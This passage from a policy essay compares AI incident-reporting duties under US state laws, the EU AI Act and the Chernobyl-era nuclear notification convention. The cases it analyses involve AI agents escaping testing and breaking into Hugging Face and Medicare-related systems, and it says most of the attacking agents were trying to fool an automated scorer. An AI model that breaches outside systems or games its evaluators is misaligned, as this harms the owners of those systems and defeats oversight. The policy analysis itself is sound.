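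None of this justifies withholding notice from the victim. A regulator that receives too many reports can ask for summaries of minor incidents, while the owner of each affected system still gets a direct warning.

### The complaint that companies want the publicity

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that AI companies talk about these incidents too much and for their own benefit. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a New York Post investigation in which industry insiders claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold "rogue AI" incidents to win rules that would keep out future competitors. Start-ups and people who release open-source models often can't afford the lawyers, auditors and safety teams that large companies can.

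Hussain finds the timing suspicious too. Hugging Face reported its intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman backed one of the proposals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the "doomsday narratives" as theatrics, though his company would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

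The order of the announcements is weak evidence of a campaign. Hugging Face, the victim, announced first, without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI had little choice by the time it announced. Anthropic may have checked its own logs after reading the news, as a careful company should.

The incidents that were reported late fit the accusation of publicity-seeking even less well. One company sent five paragraphs to a public inbox before dawn and left the prime minister to make the announcement. Google waited for the Wall Street Journal to call.

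The critics have a stronger case about how companies describe the incidents. Abhi Kumar, the co-founder of a voice AI company, thought the Hugging Face attack looked more like a failure to secure a test than a machine waking up. Kwon himself called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". Calling the model a "rogue agent" makes a dramatic headline and shifts blame to the software, even though people had decided to give an experimental model access to the live internet with reduced safeguards. Readers who accept that description may ask for new laws about superintelligence and overlook basic security failures.

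Both companies also told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be sincere and still expect to gain from such a rule. A reporting duty could be good policy even if its supporters are selfish, but legislators have reason to check what compliance would cost a company with twenty employees.

Outsiders can't tell from the published cases alone how much the companies exaggerate, because the companies chose which cases to publish. The critics are partly right about hype if the unpublished cases are mostly milder, but if some are worse, the companies have been withholding serious incidents. Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, and that organisation could compare the published cases with the unpublished ones if Anthropic let it read them.

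## What laws and company commitments require

Few laws covered these incidents, so the companies could mostly decide when to report them and to whom. By July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a law that September, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws set deadlines of days or hours, but they probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to anyone.

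### Three state laws and one definition

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, as described by the insurance publisher IRMI, and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

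| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
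| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
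| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to tell the victim | None | None | None | None |

The state reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report later. Such a report is close to a preliminary notice, so the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished analysis largely doesn't apply here.

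In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, which may be well after first detection. The Illinois act also doesn't define when a company "learns" a fact. If only an executive's knowledge counts, the company can wait to report until the news has moved up through management, as happened at the CDC, but it can't if an on-call engineer's knowledge is enough.

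The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. In all three states they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the acts give victims no right to sue over a missing report.

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An incident can qualify in four ways:

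1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

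Under this definition, if a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. The definition in California's whistleblower law, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, is slightly broader and also includes weight theft that leads to property damage.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could qualify only as deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might meet some parts of that test but doubted that it met them all. They did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators later found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, which makes deception easier to argue. The link to catastrophic risk is still hard to establish, because a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

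A developer must explain why an incident qualifies, but investigating whether a model deceived anyone may take weeks. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require it before the first report.

### The Medicare deadlines

Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. The Medicare breach shows why the definition matters more than the number of days allowed.

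OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August 2026 and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. If the breach had qualified on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour deadline (15 August) by 26 days and the 15-day deadline (27 August) by 14 days.

Only the Californian and European laws were in force in August. The breach hurt nobody, caused far less than $1 billion of damage, and involved no known deception of OpenAI, so California's law almost certainly did not apply. The European duty covers models on the European market, and this model was for internal use. The New York and Illinois laws use California's definition, so they would have made no difference even if they had taken effect a year earlier.

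If California's definition of a reportable incident had included break-ins, the existing 15-day deadline would have required a report two weeks before OpenAI's email. Shortening the deadline to one hour without changing the definition would not have had that effect.

That report would still have gone to California. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not require anyone to tell the organisation whose server the agent entered. Services Australia might eventually have heard from the US government if California had passed the report on and a federal official had then contacted the agency.

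Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap. They generally require the organisation that held people's data to warn them, which in the invented case is the booking firm or the clinics. Neither can warn patients about a login it hasn't been told about. Fischer and Presta add that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data anyway.

A broader definition of a reportable incident could also have mattered in July. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server. If that had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The length of the deadline therefore matters once an event qualifies, though a state office would also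 have needed someone able to ask the right questions in the three days before the break-in began.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety and security failures. They think a broad trigger is reasonable if the report is short, and would keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. But "unexpected" is a vague word for a statute. It is easier to establish whether an agent entered or changed someone else's system, and a trigger based on that would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

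New York may be able to widen its rules without a new law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law) allows the state's new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It is less clear whether the office could require reports of incidents outside the statutory definition.

### Europe's broader rule

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should ease the concerns of lawyers who advise companies to say nothing, though it doesn't prevent victims from suing.

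The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies may choose to sign, turns "undue delay" into numbers. The time allowed for a first report depends on what the model was involved in:

| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
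| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The days are counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. After its first report, the company updates the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Staged reporting suits an AI incident much better than a single deadline, because the company can report what it knows in the first week and explain the cause months later. If the five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, the first report would have been due by 17 August.

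The code includes cybersecurity breaches, but the act's definition of a serious incident does not name them. It lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta therefore think the definition arguably would not cover the Hugging Face attack. They note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

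Article 55 also leaves a gap for unreleased models, because its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it never released. Developers often test their newest models with fewer safeguards, so the law may apply least to the models most likely to cause this kind of incident.

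OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office despite these doubts. It later also reported that the agents had used the German wiki, something outside researchers had discovered.

### The EU inquiry into OpenAI's account

The EU's AI Office wanted more than OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the office still sent them formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

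*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but as of 6 December the Office had not announced formal proceedings.

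These follow-up powers are an advantage over the American laws. A state office may receive three lines about an incident, and the reporting rules do not oblige the developer to answer further questions. The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to fix a problem, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It prefers to begin with informal technical discussions, which may be one reason the formal requests came roughly three months after the attack.

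The main legal obstacle is the act's exemption for research. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the act covers such failures, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes similar doubts about EU powers over models that escape from testing. If the Commission loses this argument, companies may conclude that they do not have to report breakouts by unreleased models.

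If the Commission wins, it could discourage openness in a different way. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face closer scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A fine for poor containment would be easier to defend if the Commission also reduced it for companies that reported promptly, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend on the basis of their model.

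### Promises without a law behind them

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released in September 2026. The signatories promise four layers of controls and audits. These could prevent some incidents and uncover others sooner, but someone would still have to act on an audit's findings to warn victims.

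OpenAI's own commitments deal more directly with disclosure. According to PYMNTS, the company has said its industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour. OpenAI's September framework sets deadlines for publishing simpler cases but no fixed limit for complex ones. In October, Kwon went further and promised to notify affected parties immediately. If OpenAI had followed that rule in August, it would have notified Services Australia about four weeks earlier.

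This promise covers the victim, whom all four laws leave out. But OpenAI can change it, and no regulator can fine the company simply for breaking a promise it made at a hearing.

A developer could use the state laws to make such a promise binding. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalise those that fail to follow their own, although Illinois's framework requirement does not begin until 2028. If a developer wrote "we will notify the owner of any system our agents enter within 24 hours" into that framework, breaking the promise could lead to a fine. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to write something vaguer.

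Australia has no reporting duty yet, but its government has agreed to consider one. Because the government has not yet drafted a rule, it could avoid the main weakness of the American laws by requiring notice to the owner of the affected system.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

Governments have written a notification rule quickly before. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force a month later.

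The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety, even if nobody has died. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that "are or may be" affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body. It must also notify the IAEA.

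The initial notice covers what happened, when and where. The country then sends any other information that could help others limit the harm, such as the assumed cause, the weather and measurements of the release, and updates it as the situation develops. Each member must also name a contact point, and the IAEA must have one available at all times. Services Australia, by comparison, received OpenAI's warning in an inbox that it checked once a day.

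The convention has a vaguer deadline than the American AI laws but a much more useful trigger. It covers harm that may still happen, and the warning goes to those who could suffer it. An equivalent rule for AI could apply whenever an agent has entered, or may have entered, a system in another country. The developer would tell its own government and the system's owner, and that government would tell the other country's government.

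Another weakness of the convention is that it sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no country notified the others of one. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe. The neighbours at least knew that something had happened, because they had detectors. Few victims of an AI intrusion would have equivalent detectors, so an AI agreement would depend even more on the willingness of countries and companies to report.

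### Confidential reports or public ones

The three American states exempt individual reports from public-records requests. Each will instead publish a yearly summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Confidentiality has advantages. A report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a company is likely to be franker if its competitors cannot read it. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents when the law protected them. Confidentiality still matters when reporting is mandatory, because the developer has to judge whether an unclear incident qualifies, and it will be readier to decide that it does if the report won't end up in the news.

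The Danish law protected individual controllers, while the state laws also protect the company. A hospital deciding whether to let a developer's agents into its systems could not look up how often those agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Public-records requests uncovered the infections at Texas A&M, and emails tabled in parliament revealed most of what is known about the timing of the Medicare notice. But an Illinois journalist who asked for a developer's incident report could lawfully be refused.

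The yearly summaries won't make up for this if very few incidents qualify. An official who has received only one report has nothing to combine it with, and may struggle to describe it without identifying the company. California's first summary could omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year it covers.

Secrecy from the public also does little good if the office that receives a report can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with the federal government and close allies, under rules that protect confidential material. They want governments to warn vulnerable companies. They also defend public discussion, because many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

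The case for confidentiality is strongest in the first weeks, when the facts are uncertain and a repair may be unfinished. Regulators could receive a full report at once and publish it after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the developer gave a specific reason to hold something back. Illinois already requires developers that remove information from safety frameworks and other documents they must publish to describe what sort of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. Extending that rule to incident reports would let outsiders challenge a cut without first seeing the removed material.
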